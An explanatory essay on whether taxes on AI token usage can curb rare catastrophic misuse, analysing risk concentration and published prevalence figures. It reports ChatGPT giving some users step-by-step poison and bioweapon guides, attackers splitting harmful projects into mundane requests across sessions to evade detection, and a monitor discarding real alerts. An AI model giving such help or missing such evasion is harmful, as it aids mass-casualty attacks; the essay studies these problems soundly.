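# Rare dangerous AI queries and the limits of taxes on usage volume

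## Taxes on AI usage and the objection that they miss dangerous use

The amount of a volume-based tax on artificial intelligence depends on how much AI people use, whatever they use it for. Politicians, investors and researchers proposed several such taxes in 2026, mostly to raise money for workers who lose their jobs to automation. A smaller group of writers sees taxes on AI as a way to make the technology safer. They argue that if every use carries some risk to other people, a charge on every use should reduce the total risk. The objection is that nearly all of the danger may come from a few people trying to build a weapon or bring down a power grid. A tax on everyone's usage would then collect its money from students, programmers and offices, and add a trivial sum to the costs of the few who are dangerous.

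### Tokens, calls and two ways to tax them

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Developers first train a model, which is a large one-time expense, and then run it to answer requests, which is called inference. An individual usually sends requests through a chat window. A company's software sends them as API calls, through an application programming interface (API) that lets one program use another. A call can hold a ten-word question or an entire book, so a tax per call is quite different from a tax per token.

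Providers already count tokens because they charge their large customers by the token. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Representative Greg Casar (2026) gives this as a reason a token tax is feasible.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes two forms of tax on AI usage. A per-unit tax is a fixed sum for each token or call, and an ad valorem tax is a percentage of the sale value. A per-unit tax raises the price of cheaper models by a larger percentage. If one model sells for $10 per million tokens and a small one sells for 25 cents, a per-unit tax of 50 cents per million tokens raises the first price by 5% and triples the second, while a 2% ad valorem tax raises both by 2%. Neither tax depends on what the tokens are used for.

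Tokens are also an awkward unit to tax. In their position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). A flat charge per token would therefore tax the same message more heavily in some languages than in others. They propose separate rates for different families of models.

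### Raising money and correcting harm

A corrective tax is meant to make people pay for harm they cause others, while most taxes are meant to raise revenue. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920 with examples such as factory smoke. A factory's owner pays for coal and labor but not for the harm its smoke does to the neighbors, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner paid for that harm too. A tax equal to the cost of the harm removes the owner's incentive to make the extra smoke.

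Corrective taxes and revenue taxes need different designs. Faivre and Cen write that the rate of a corrective tax should be close to the marginal external harm, meaning the expected harm to others from one more unit of the activity. The tax base, which is what the government measures and taxes, should be the harmful activity itself or the nearest measurable stand-in, and the payer should be able to reduce it. A revenue tax does not have to track harm. Its rate should be just high enough to raise the money needed, so that it disturbs useful activity as little as possible.

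A corrective tax works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Much of the dispute over usage taxes and misuse is about whether a token also does roughly the same harm whoever uses it.

### What the current proposals are for

The most detailed proposal in the United States is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Casar introduced in the House of Representatives on August 6, 2026. According to its official record, the bill is meant to tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and set up a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the tax would start at 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever yields more.

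Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and rise when it goes higher. The bill summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* gives the measure as the U-4 rate, which includes discouraged people who have stopped looking for work. The summary also describes the token calculation as 2% of the fair market value of the tokens a company processes. At the starting rates, the bill would therefore work as a 3% tax on revenue for most sellers. The token calculation would yield more only if that market value exceeded one and a half times the company's taxable AI revenue, as might happen at a firm that gives away a lot of usage.

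In an August 2026 interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar says the tax uses two calculations because a company could otherwise reduce what it owes by redefining a token.

The bill's stated aims concern work. The sponsors' announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), describes a tax that would pay for jobs in building, infrastructure and care, and partly offset the tax advantage companies now gain when they automate jobs. The tax is therefore partly corrective, but the harm it is meant to correct is layoffs. Casar also counts slower adoption of AI by big companies as a benefit, since it would give workers time to adapt. He mentions dangers from out-of-control AI near the end of the op-ed, where he lists safety protocols among the other policies the country will need.

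In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax on AI tokens. Digital Today reports that commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens, with open-source models and models running on personal devices exempt. According to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*, the tax is meant to push large operators toward efficiency and better energy management and to raise perhaps $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt. Raising that much at less than 50 cents per million would require more than 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year. The exemptions make sense as a way to protect tinkerers and small developers, but they would be strange in a tax on misuse, because a person with something to hide has good reason to run a model at home.

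Irwin and colleagues define their token tax as a percentage markup at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, for example, a provider that bills $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, and only to AI companies with revenue above some threshold. Irwin and colleagues argue that AI safety research has concentrated on the risks of more capable systems and neglected economic risks. Their tax is meant to address four of the latter: shrinking government revenue, falling living standards, citizens' loss of influence over the state, and inequality between countries.

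The exemption for business customers comes from public finance. Korinek and Lockwood, in Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), argue that token taxes should work like retail sales taxes, because a tax on sales between businesses accumulates at each stage of production and discourages firms from using AI. This is sound advice for raising revenue, but the exemption would need a separate defense in a tax meant to reduce dangerous use, because an attacker's purposes don't depend on whether the account belongs to a consumer or a company.

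Other proposals have similar motives. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now; figure out exactly what to do with the funds later*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants the money to support displaced workers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats a token tax as a penalty on wasteful use. In its summary of what such taxes can do besides raise revenue, Ramzanali's catalogue *34 Ways to Tax AI* (October 2026) lists making companies pay their fair share, making data centers cover their costs to communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking power, but does not mention misuse.

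Missing dangerous users does not by itself make any of these plans fail at its own goal. A tax that funds child care jobs, for example, does not need to deter terrorists. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, researchers at the Brookings Institution, suggest asking of any AI tax what lawmakers want to accomplish and what a tax can do about it. The objection about rare misuse applies only when someone proposes a tax on usage volume to reduce the risk of such misuse.

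### The tax as a price on risk

Reuven Avi-Yonah and three coauthors propose tax as a supplement to other ways of limiting the harmful effects of autonomous AI, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Avi-Yonah et al* (2026). Faivre and Cen list cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse among the costs that AI companies impose on others without paying for them, but they are cautious about pricing these costs. The expected harm from attacks is uncertain until somebody misuses a model, and pricing based on a poor measure of harm can leave harmful activity too cheap or burden beneficial activity.

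The clearest early case of a usage tax with a safety purpose is an email from Brian Slesinsky, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2023 as *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*. Slesinsky wanted a small charge on each API call, similar to the Tobin tax that some economists have proposed for currency trades. He was worried about automation. A chatbot that waits for a person to type gives that person time to think and to walk away, whereas a model that keeps calling itself can act faster than its owner can follow. A charge per call costs a chat user almost nothing but adds up when a model runs in an endless loop. The volume of use is part of the danger in this case, so taxing each call makes more sense than it would for a lone user asking about pathogens.

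Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* while GPT-4 was still the current model. Mowshowitz's main objection was that a charge on calls taxes the everyday use of AI, which benefits people and adds little risk with each additional use, but leaves the training of ever larger models untaxed. The charge would mostly discourage small, useful requests. It could also push customers toward the most powerful models, because a fixed fee per call gives them a reason to get more out of each call.

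Mowshowitz then considered the case closest to Slesinsky's, an automated agent that gets out of control without threatening human survival. Mowshowitz argued that API fees would rarely be the main expense of such a project, so a tax would have to be enormous to deter anyone. A tax authority also has no easy way to collect from a model on a private computer or one that has escaped its owner's control, and it works far too slowly to stop either. Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs that rises faster than the size of the run.

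Mowshowitz's argument is a precursor of the objection about rare misuse. Mowshowitz saw the danger mainly in training, so the remedy was to tax a stage earlier than use. In the later objection, harm can come from use, but only from a small fraction of it, so the remedy is to identify that fraction. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. The point about expense is common to both and holds wherever the danger starts.

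### The objection in four premises

Set out in full, the objection needs four claims.

1. Catastrophic misuse comes from a tiny share of use. Catastrophic misuse here means deliberate use of AI to cause very large harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. The share could refer to queries, conversations or accounts, and the figure will differ between them. Usage records can show how often people make dangerous requests, but a low count does not prove that those requests account for most of the expected harm.

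2. The tax treats every unit alike. A token in a recipe costs the same as a token in a plan to poison a reservoir. This is strictly true of a fixed charge per token. A percentage tax takes more from users of expensive models, and if those models are also the more dangerous ones, it follows risk a little, by accident.

3. Misusers barely respond to the added cost. Economists measure price responsiveness by elasticity, the percentage change in use for each one percent change in price. A person planning an attack already faces the cost of materials, months of work and the prospect of prison, and a slightly higher bill for tokens is unlikely to decide the matter. The premise looks weaker for criminals who run AI at scale for profit, since they may have real token bills and thin margins.

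4. Better-aimed instruments exist. Candidates include classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block requests judged dangerous, and trusted access, under which a provider opens sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The objection needs this claim because a clumsy tool can still be worth using when there is no other.

Suppose an AI service receives a million queries of 10,000 tokens each, ten of them from people preparing a catastrophe. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens comes to half a cent per query and raises $5,000, of which the ten dangerous queries contribute five cents. If the tax is a hundred times higher, the dangerous queries contribute $5, while everyone else pays almost $500,000 and presumably gives up a good deal of useful work to avoid paying more. This problem is called dilution, meaning that the tax is a weak price on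 harm because most of the use it covers is harmless. A higher rate is unlikely to fix it, and the economics of a uniform tax on uneven harms makes this point more exact.

If all four premises hold, a volume-based tax is a bad way to reduce catastrophic misuse, because nearly all of it falls on harmless use and dangerous users carry on much as before. A government that wanted less misuse would do better to put its effort into the more targeted policies. The tax may still be a good way to pay for jobs or discourage waste, and the objection doesn't apply to those purposes.

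A tax on AI usage could also help address misuse indirectly, even if it deters no attackers. Faivre and Cen argue that AI taxes could pay for the auditors, testing tools and expert staff that oversight requires, but they add that the revenue won't necessarily go to oversight unless the law reserves it for that. According to PRIA's summary, H.R. 10044 instead puts all of its revenue into the trust fund for the new jobs agency and its grants.

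## What it means for misuse risk to be concentrated

The objection's first premise is that catastrophic misuse comes from a tiny share of use. Almost any rare disaster will seem to confirm this. Suppose one user in a hundred million poisons a city's water with a model's help. That user may have been the only dangerous one all along, or a great many users may each have had a small chance of causing such a disaster. A tax on every use would be hopeless in the first case and quite reasonable in the second, so the premise needs a definition of concentrated risk that distinguishes the two.

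### Ranking uses by expected harm

The expected harm of a use is the probability that it leads to harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Put every use in a given period in order, from the highest expected harm to the lowest. The concentration at a fraction q is then

C(q) = expected harm from the most dangerous fraction q of uses ÷ expected harm from all uses

If the most dangerous 1% of queries account for 80% of the expected harm, C(1%) is 80%. If all queries are equally dangerous, C(1%) is 1%. The objection holds only if C(q) is close to 100% when q is very small.

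Economists draw the same kind of curve for incomes, and criminologists draw it for crime, to show what share of a city's crime occurs on its worst streets. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues argue in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration* that the curve should describe each place's underlying rate of crime instead of the number of crimes there. The choice matters even more for catastrophes, because there are so few to count.

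### Two worlds with the same expected harm

Suppose an AI service answers a million queries a year. In world A, ten of the queries come from people planning an attack, and each of the ten has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The other 999,990 are harmless. In world B, every query has the same one-in-ten-million chance of causing $1 billion of harm.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
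| Queries that carry any risk | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm of each risky query | $10 million | $100 |
| Total expected harm | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of at least one disaster in the year | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Share of expected harm from the ten most dangerous queries | 100% | 0.001% |

In both worlds, about nine years in ten have no disaster. When a disaster happens, investigators in either world can trace it to one query in a million. But only in world A could anyone have said beforehand that some queries were more dangerous than others.

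In world B, a flat charge of $100 per query makes each user pay exactly the expected harm of their own query. If usage stays the same, the charge also raises $100 million in world A, but only $1,000 of that comes from the ten dangerous queries, which carry $100 million of expected harm.

World B may sound contrived, but a model that occasionally gives a harmful answer to anybody would create risk of this kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the arithmetic: a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. (Most harmful outputs are a very long way from a billion-dollar disaster.)

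Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use two measures that show the difference between worlds A and B. Worst-query risk is the probability that the most dangerous query in a set produces the bad behavior, and aggregate risk is the probability that at least one query in the set does. If the bad behavior is a disaster, aggregate risk is nearly the same in both worlds, but worst-query risk is 1% in world A and one in ten million in world B. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk often comes from the queries with the highest probabilities, which is closer to world A, but that low probabilities can also add up at scale. Their probabilities cover what a model writes, not what the user means to do with it. Deliberate misuse also requires bad intent, which most people lack, and that is a reason to expect something closer to world A.

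### Rare, severe, concentrated and identifiable

Discussions of AI misuse often conflate four properties of harm. Harm is rare if it seldom happens and severe if it is very large when it does. It is concentrated if a small fraction of uses accounts for most of the expected harm, and identifiable in advance if someone able to act can pick out those uses before the harm occurs.

Disasters are equally rare and severe in worlds A and B, but only world A has concentrated risk. Harm can also be concentrated without being rare or severe. For example, a handful of accounts that send scam messages all day might cause most of the fraud on a service, even if each scam takes only a few hundred dollars.

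The ten queries in world A may be impossible to identify, because the attackers' questions may look like everybody else's. The objection's claim that better-targeted instruments exist depends on identifying those queries. Someone could prove that the risk is extremely concentrated and still have no way to target it.

### Why hindsight exaggerates concentration

Criminologists have argued for years about how to measure concentration. Studies of several cities found that half of all crime occurs on roughly 4% to 6% of street segments. Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, tested the usual measures on simulated populations in which every person had the same risk of becoming a victim, so a sound measure should have found no concentration. When crime was very rare, however, the most common measure showed 10% of people suffering all of it. Even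 when everyone can expect one crime a year, chance alone means that 37% of people will suffer none. Prieto Curiel concluded that most of the measures mainly reflect the fact that crime is rare or that it fluctuates.

Mohler and colleagues found the same bias in real data. They divided Chicago into 6,524 squares and looked at the city's 8,911 homicides from 2001 to 2017, a little over 500 a year, so most squares had none in any given year. The worst 5% of squares had about 35% of homicides when concentration was measured from each year's counts. The figure fell to about 15% when they used the counts to estimate the spread of underlying homicide rates across the squares and measured concentration from those rates. That is still three times the share that an even spread would give, but less than half the share that a single year's counts suggest. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*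 (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) also builds on work showing that measured concentration can be partly a mechanical artifact.

AI catastrophes would be far rarer than homicides in Chicago, and there are vastly more AI queries than squares on a map of the city. If there were one disaster in a million queries, a simple count would put 100% of the harm in 0.0001% of the use, whether the risk had been concentrated in a few queries or spread evenly across all of them.

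Medical spending shows that costs can be concentrated in a group that is hard to identify beforehand. In the United States, the 5% of people on Medicare (public health insurance, mostly for people over 65) who die in a given year account for about 21% of its spending. *Predictive modeling of US healthcare spending in late life* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) used a model trained on Medicare records to predict who would die within a year. People with a predicted chance of death above 50% accounted for less than 5% of spending, though critics often take the 21% figure as proof of waste on hopeless cases. *Predicting mortality and visualizing health care spending by predicted mortality* (Hansen, Mortensen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis for Danes over 65. Those who died accounted for 13% of spending, and those with a predicted chance of death above 50% accounted for 2.8%.

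Better prediction would probably not change this much. Einav and colleagues built an artificial predictor by nudging each person's predicted risk of death toward their actual outcome. It ranked people by risk better than any real model in the literature, but the people it gave more than a 47% chance of dying still accounted for only 5% of spending. When an outcome is rare, few cases are close to certain, even with an excellent ranking.

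The risk of death among Medicare patients was concentrated. The riskiest 5% had a predicted chance of dying of about 25% or more, compared with an average of 5%, so they accounted for at least a quarter of expected deaths, but most of them still lived. Misuse could follow the same pattern. A provider might correctly identify the thousand accounts that carry most of the danger, and nearly all of their users might never harm anyone.

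### How concentration depends on who is looking

Probabilities depend on what a person knows, so concentration does too. In world A, for example, the ten attackers might ask ordinary-looking chemistry questions that the provider can't tell apart from those of 9,990 other people.

The attackers know their own purpose, so they know that each of their queries carries an expected harm of $10 million. The provider sees the text and the account, so it can narrow the danger down to 10,000 queries, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster and an expected harm of $10,000. As far as the provider can tell, the top 1% of queries carry all of the risk, but the top 0.001% carry only a thousandth of it. The tax authority sees only a count of a million queries, each with an expected harm of $100, so it can't tell world A from world B.

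The total is $100 million for all three observers, and only the ranking changes. Averaging over uses that an observer can't tell apart never makes risk look more concentrated, and usually makes it look less concentrated. So the objection is strongest when the provider can see differences in risk that a tax on volume doesn't reflect.

Taxes on usage volume ignore those differences partly by design. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in putting a price on a measurable activity without prescribing technical rules or settling disputes over what AI is. The measure can still be crude. In their example of a tax on data centers, utilities already measure the electricity, but separating out the part used for AI is much harder. The audits that Irwin and colleagues propose for a token tax begin by verifying tokens from outside the system, and a correct token count doesn't show anyone's purpose. A tax office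 could set more precise charges if it read people's queries, but hardly anyone would want it to.

Users and providers can also fail to see what a request is for. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a platform for researchers that hid its users' requests by sending them through a service that keeps no data. The report also discusses Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A person who asks an AI a question may likewise not know what the answer is for.

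### The same question from two people

Suppose a vaccine researcher and a scientist in a weapons program send a model identically worded questions about how a virus escapes the immune system. Someone who knows both purposes would judge the first query harmless and the second dangerous. A provider that has only the text must assign both the same expected harm, which is the average over everyone who might plausibly ask.

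Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, recommends this reasoning. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, since a model's replies work more like policies than individual decisions. Some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to cause harm. Other tasks are fine even when most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

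The expected harm of answering a question is the share of askers who are dangerous, times the chance that the answer lets one of them succeed, times the size of the harm. With a 1% chance of success and a harm of $1 billion, the expected harm is $10,000 per answer if one asker in 1,000 is dangerous, which is more than most answers are worth. If one in a million is dangerous, it is $10. At that rate, refusing to answer makes sense mainly when the harm is much larger than $1 billion, the answer makes success much more likely, or the answer is worth very little to everyone else.

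More information can split the group. In one case Anthropic describes, investigators were more concerned about a virology grant application because the work would take place at a military research institute. Trusted access works on the same principle. If the provider's checks are good, it no longer assigns the vaccine researcher and the weapons scientist the same average risk, and its ranking moves closer to the one a fully informed observer would make.

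### Queries, accounts and campaigns

The share of use that is dangerous also depends on the unit of use, even when the danger is the same. Suppose the million queries in world A come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each. The dangerous ones are 0.001% of queries. If one account sent all ten, 0.01% of accounts are dangerous, and if ten accounts sent one each, 0.1% are. Now suppose that each dangerous query is a long automated job of a million tokens, while the others use 1,000 tokens each. Dangerous use is still 0.001% of queries but about 1% of tokens, and the share of tokens is what matters for a tax per token.

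Risk tends to look more concentrated when it is measured over smaller units. Mohler and colleagues note that crime counts look more concentrated when researchers divide a city into smaller areas, at least partly because more of the areas have no crimes. Similarly, if one in a million queries is dangerous, the share of accounts that send dangerous queries may be much larger.

Accounts are an imperfect stand-in for people, because one group may use several accounts and unrelated people may share one. Anthropic linked nine accounts to one group developing military drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Another account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers used it.

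A harmful project made up of ordinary requests is a harder case. For example, someone might make 200 requests for price quotes, translations, supplier searches and spreadsheets, all of which help them buy parts for a weapon. Anthropic investigated a procurement effort of roughly this kind and said its requests "seem individually mundane". If the whole project has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, its expected harm is $10 million, but it is unclear how much of that to attribute to each request.

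If the project would fail without any one of the 200 requests, the marginal external harm of each is the full $10 million, and these figures add up to $2 billion, 200 times the actual harm. If the buyer could easily do any single task by hand, the marginal harm of each request is close to zero, even though the 200 together may still make the project possible. Splitting the harm evenly assigns $50,000 to each request but doesn't help a provider decide which one to stop.

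The sensible unit for such a case is the campaign, meaning all the requests that serve one harmful purpose, across sessions and accounts. Expected harm and the tax on the project can both be properly totaled at that level, but campaigns are the hardest unit to observe. *Claude's Constitution* mentions users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic found weapons developers who spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. If they also spread it over several companies, none of those companies could see the whole campaign from its own records.

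### What a record without disasters can show

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence about expected harm. In world A or world B, a service has about a 61% chance of getting through five years without one. At the usual 95% standard, five such years are compatible with a yearly chance of disaster anywhere from close to zero to as high as 45%, so they aren't grounds for either reassurance or alarm. And because disasters are almost equally likely in the two worlds, we can't tell from the record whether risk is concentrated or shared by every user.

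The fixed $1 billion loss makes the problem look easier than it is, since real losses vary in size. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones, though rare, are common enough to account for much of the total. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of such losses, the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where α measures how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1.1, losses above $2 billion are a little less than half as common as losses above $1 billion, and the worst 0.1% of incidents account for about 53% of expected harm. A record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of including none of these, so adding up past damage will usually give too low an estimate. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless something limits how large a loss can be.

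Concentration is different from heavy-tailed losses because it concerns which uses carry the risk, not how large the losses are. If losses in world B were heavy-tailed, one incident could easily account for most of the damage in a century, even though every query was equally dangerous when its user sent it.

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures before they occur. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to answer billions. For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if the query usually doesn't produce one. They then use the ten highest scores and extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, to predict the highest probabilities in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor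 of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts can estimate how often a model is likely to give dangerous help, but not how much damage a person could do with it, and the heavy tail would be in the damage.

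## How often dangerous requests appear in usage records

Prevalence is the share of queries, conversations or accounts that are dangerous. The companies that run AI models can best measure it, but they publish little about it. The most informative count comes from a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

### 133 million exchanges without filters

Anthropic runs classifiers that block its models from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes this to a marker for internal traffic, which turned off both blocking and logging. No reviewer received the conversations at the time, and Anthropic later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

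About 50,000 people had this access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, about 2,700 each. The vast majority could talk freely with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had typed during those months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers to find weaknesses. Anthropic's staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

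| Flagged transcripts | Number | Per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged as high risk | 1,197 | 9.0 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 5.7 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 62 | 0.5 |
| Clearly concerning misuse among the 62 | 0 | 0 |

About 95% of the flags therefore came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Treating the raw count as a measure of suspicious use would have overstated such use nearly twentyfold. Ordinary services also have testers, including academics and hobbyists who try to break models for fun, but a provider can't always tell which accounts belong to testers.

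The figure of 0.5 per million also depends heavily on the choice of unit. If each of the 62 transcripts came from a different contractor, about one contractor in 800 produced one, or 1,240 per million.

### What zero cases can rule out

Finding no misuse doesn't show that the rate is zero. Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If each trial has a small probability p of producing a case, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is approximately e^(−pn). The upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn is about 3 at that limit, so p is about 3/n.

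With 133 million exchanges, the limit is 3 ÷ 133,000,000, or about 2.3 in 100 million. There are good reasons to think this limit doesn't apply to the public. If it did, a service that handled a billion exchanges a day would see at most about 23 cases of misuse daily.

To begin with, the exchanges were not independent. A person who wants a weapon may send hundreds of messages about it, and a person who doesn't will probably send none, however long they work. The number of people is a better guide to how many separate chances there were to observe a would-be attacker. With 50,000 people and no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 60 per million people. On a service with 700 million users, that would leave room for 42,000 dangerous ones. (The true number could still be close to zero.)

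Paid contractors also differ from the public. They had assigned work, and since Anthropic didn't know that the filters were off, an outsider had no particular reason to seek a job there. But getting hired would not have been hard. Outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic writes that many of them could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's first category of chemical and biological risk. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes these actors as individuals or small groups with limited resources who might use AI to get chemical or biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

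That concession weakens the case for narrowing the 1,197 flags to 62. A real attacker working as a red-teamer would ask for dangerous biology all day and look like any other tester, so their transcripts would be among the 378 that Anthropic attributed to testing. Staff read 30 of those. Finding nothing wrong in a random sample of 30 would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that as many as 34 of the 378 were something worse. There is no sign that any were.

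An exchange is presumably one message and its reply, while a transcript can hold a long conversation, so dividing flagged transcripts by total exchanges makes flags look rarer than they would be as a share of conversations. If the average transcript held ten exchanges, there were about 13 million transcripts, Sonnet 5 flagged 90 per million of them, and the 62 come to almost 5 per million.

Finally, Sonnet 5 could have missed some real cases. If a reviewer catches only a fraction s of them, the limit from the rule of three rises to 3/(n × s), so missing half the cases doubles the limit. Nobody has published s for this review. For a project made up of requests that each look ordinary, s could be close to zero, which would make the limit meaningless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes it as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5's instructions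 covered biological content, so the result has no bearing on cyberattacks. It read what people typed, so the count measures what they asked for, not how much help they got.

Such misses happen in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reviews test results for the two-stage system Anthropic uses to monitor its staff's AI agents. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems the first stage had caught.

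A review can also miss cases because the relevant records were never included in it. Anthropic reported that an earlier search for security incidents during model testing had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and this identified the same four incidents. Those incidents involved the behavior of models under test, not of users, but they show how one omission can change a very small count, such as the contractor review's count of zero attackers.

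Anthropic reasonably considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is good evidence that large numbers of people doing paid work with an unfiltered model don't start asking for help with biological weapons, but it is much weaker evidence about people who go to a model for that purpose.

### Users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and weapons

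In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies. OpenAI told the paper that most of the queries were about poisons. Scientists and defense experts later looked at the material to judge how accurate and helpful ChatGPT had been.

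The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates the requests to the whole period since that summer, which would spread the same number over about a year. It also reports that some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report anyone to the authorities, and the law does not require it to.

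OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, the known cases amount to 0.3 to 1.3 per million users. The share would be lower if the denominator included everyone who used ChatGPT at any point in the period, and higher if OpenAI missed some of the people making these requests.

The Journal's figure for ChatGPT is close to Anthropic's 0.5 per million, but only by coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is per exchange. Counted per person, the 62 contractor transcripts come to as many as 1,240 per million, roughly a thousand times the rate for ChatGPT. The gap probably exists because the two companies counted different things, not because contractors who rate chatbot answers are a thousand times more interested in biological weapons than the public. Anthropic had a model read every message and flag anything that seemed high risk, and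 its staff then decided that none of the 62 was clearly misuse. The Journal's number covers people whom OpenAI had noticed and considered serious enough to discuss.

The number also combines very different dangers. A person asking about poison may want to kill a spouse, which is a crime but not catastrophic misuse as the objection to usage taxes defines it. Others may have been writing a novel, testing the chatbot or satisfying a morbid curiosity. Since most of the queries concerned poisons, fewer people probably asked about biological weapons than "hundreds" suggests, and fewer still meant to build one, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how many fewer.

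### Research tied to adversarial states

A provider can search for worrying institutions instead of alarming words. Anthropic searched 30 days of use for biological research connected to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science.

An effort, like a campaign, groups requests by purpose, so the result is hard to compare with counts of exchanges or users. One effort might be a dozen people making thousands of requests, or one student asking a single question. Multiplying by twelve to get 420 a year would also be wrong, since a laboratory that used Claude in one month probably used it in the next.

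The number measures affiliation more than danger, since a university with military ties may employ hundreds of people who study crop diseases. The search could also find only users whose connection to an institution was visible. It could easily miss the person it is most important to find, a weapons scientist with a personal email address, a foreign payment card and a vaguely worded question.

Published cases are an even poorer basis for estimating how often dangerous requests occur. Anthropic says that the operations in its misuse report are the most notable and novel ones its investigators found, not typical misuse. It chose them to be informative, so counting them shows only how many cases it decided to write about.

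Until September 2026, there were hardly any public cases to count. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes the company's statement that no AI developer had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. A count of companies' public disclosures a month earlier would have found none. That count would have reflected what companies publish, so arguments based on the absence of known cases should be treated with caution.

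### Eleven million banned accounts

Breaking the rules is far more common than anything described so far. Anthropic reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

Anthropic's 11.4 million account bans cover violations of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on which countries it serves. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country can lose an account without ever asking a harmful question, and one person can open and lose many accounts. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason or give the total number of accounts, so the figure can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse, or even of rule-breaking in general.

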